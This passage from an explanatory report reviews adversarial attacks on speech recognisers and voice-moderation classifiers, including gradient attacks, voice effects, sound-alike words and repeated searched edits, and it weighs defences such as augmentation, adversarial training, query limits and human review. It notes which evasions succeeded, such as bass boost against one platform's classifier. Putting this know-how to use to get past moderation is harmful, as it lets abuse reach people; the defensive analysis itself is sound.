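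Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks can improve together. In Olivier and Raj's tests, larger versions of Whisper resisted both white noise and attacks better than small ones, and Shah and colleagues found the same general tendency across models. These recognisers also differ in design and training data, and an attack may suit one design better than another, so experiments that change only the training give clearer evidence.

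Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of speech recogniser with and without background noise, echo and changes of speed. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make each one output a chosen sentence. The extra training helped two of the four. For one, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 74%, and the attack needed a change about 3 dB louder. For the other, the rate fell only from 98% to 96%, with a change about 4 dB louder. The attack still succeeded every time against the remaining two. The researchers recommend such training as a routine step, which seems sensible because it also improves performance in noise, but the attack remains a serious threat when it still succeeds in 74% to 100% of cases.

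Gains of 3 or 4 dB are roughly what Ford and colleagues' formula predicts. Doubling the distance to the nearest error is a gain of only 6 dB, and it requires a huge drop in errors under ordinary noise. Weakness to ordinary noise and weakness to computed noise can therefore share a cause even though a large improvement on ordinary noise brings only a small improvement on computed noise.

Protection seems to carry over more usefully in the opposite direction, from computed attacks to ordinary noise. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, found that recognisers trained on examples from the one-step gradient attack coped better with noise and different microphones. Combined with another training method, this cut word errors on a standard noise test by 23%. Nafez and colleagues' defence (2026), which also trains on computed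 perturbations, had a similar side effect. Background babble added 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points to the defended recognisers' error rates, compared with 3.3 to 10.4 points for ordinary ones.

But a defended model's error rate can rise less in noise and still be higher than the undefended model's. The defended version of Whisper got 12.0% of words wrong on clean Polish and 13.2% in babble, while the undefended version got 9.6% and 12.9% wrong. The defended version's error rate rose less because it was already higher on clean speech. Under heavy telephone compression, the defence did help, reducing the share of words wrong from 17.8% to 15.6%.

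Other tests from 2026 show that computed noise still harms speech recognition far more than random noise does. In Prescott and colleagues' experiments, random noise of up to 0.01 per sample raised the word error rate of Whisper's base version only from 5.3% to 5.6%. A computed change within the same limit raised it to 82.1%, although quality scores for the two kinds of altered speech were nearly the same. These results don't establish how well recognisers much newer than Whisper would perform.

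There is less evidence on defences against users' tricks. Chen and colleagues' result with Kenansville suggests that adversarial training does little against changes made by signal processing. Wang and colleagues reported no tests of their retrained classifier against gradient attacks, so it may be as easy to fool with a computed perturbation as it was before. Even recent work on speech classifiers tends to leave out everyday edits. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) covers keywords, intent, speakers and emotions, which are closer to moderation than transcription is. It tests its defence with attacks designed against it, but they all make small changes to the samples, with a main test level of 30 dB. Doing well in such a test would not show that a defence can handle an insult altered by ring modulation.

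### Choosing a remedy for each kind of failure

The remedy for ordinary errors is better data. If a classifier misses insults spoken in an Indian or Singaporean accent, the developer needs more speech in those accents, labelled by people who understand it. Wang and colleagues' retraining probably worked partly this way, because two-thirds of their clips in the row for sound-alike words were accented speech. Adversarial training is a poor choice for these errors because it usually makes a model slightly worse on ordinary recordings.

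The best-supported defence against user-made evasions is training on the effects that people use, as long as the developer keeps the false-positive rate fixed and adds new effects when they appear. A service that transcribes speech first can train its recogniser on the same effects. That won't help with sound-alike words, so the text filter has to judge the whole sentence instead of single words to catch them.

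Searched edits depend on repeated attempts, so a platform can defend against them without changing the model. If an edit works 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, allowing five independent tries instead of 50 cuts the chance of success from 92% to 23%. A platform can also slow the search by limiting failed attempts, delaying the verdict, or returning a yes or no instead of a score. These measures do little against a trick that works the first time, such as bass boost on the original Roblox classifier. They also fail if the attacker can run the search on a downloaded copy and the result transfers to the platform's own model.

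Adversarial training is a worthwhile defence against computed perturbations only where attackers have both the skill and a model to work on. Chen and colleagues got their best results by combining it with a random step that groups similar slices of speech and replaces each group with its average. Under the strongest PGD attack they tried, the combination identified 60.6% of recordings correctly, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The attack also needed 27,500 runs of the model per recording instead of 100, so a limit on queries would stop anyone who had to run it against the live system. However, another attack succeeded almost every time once its noise reached an SNR of about 16 dB, and an insult would probably still be clear at that level.

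Human review works whatever the cause of the failure, because a listener can still understand the sound and correct the error. A moderator can remove abuse without knowing whether the speaker had a bad microphone, a voice changer or a program. Choosing which clips to review is harder. Clips with strong voice effects can score close to zero, so listening only to those just below the threshold would miss many of them. Reports from players are a better way to find these clips, because the person who received the insult has already understood it.
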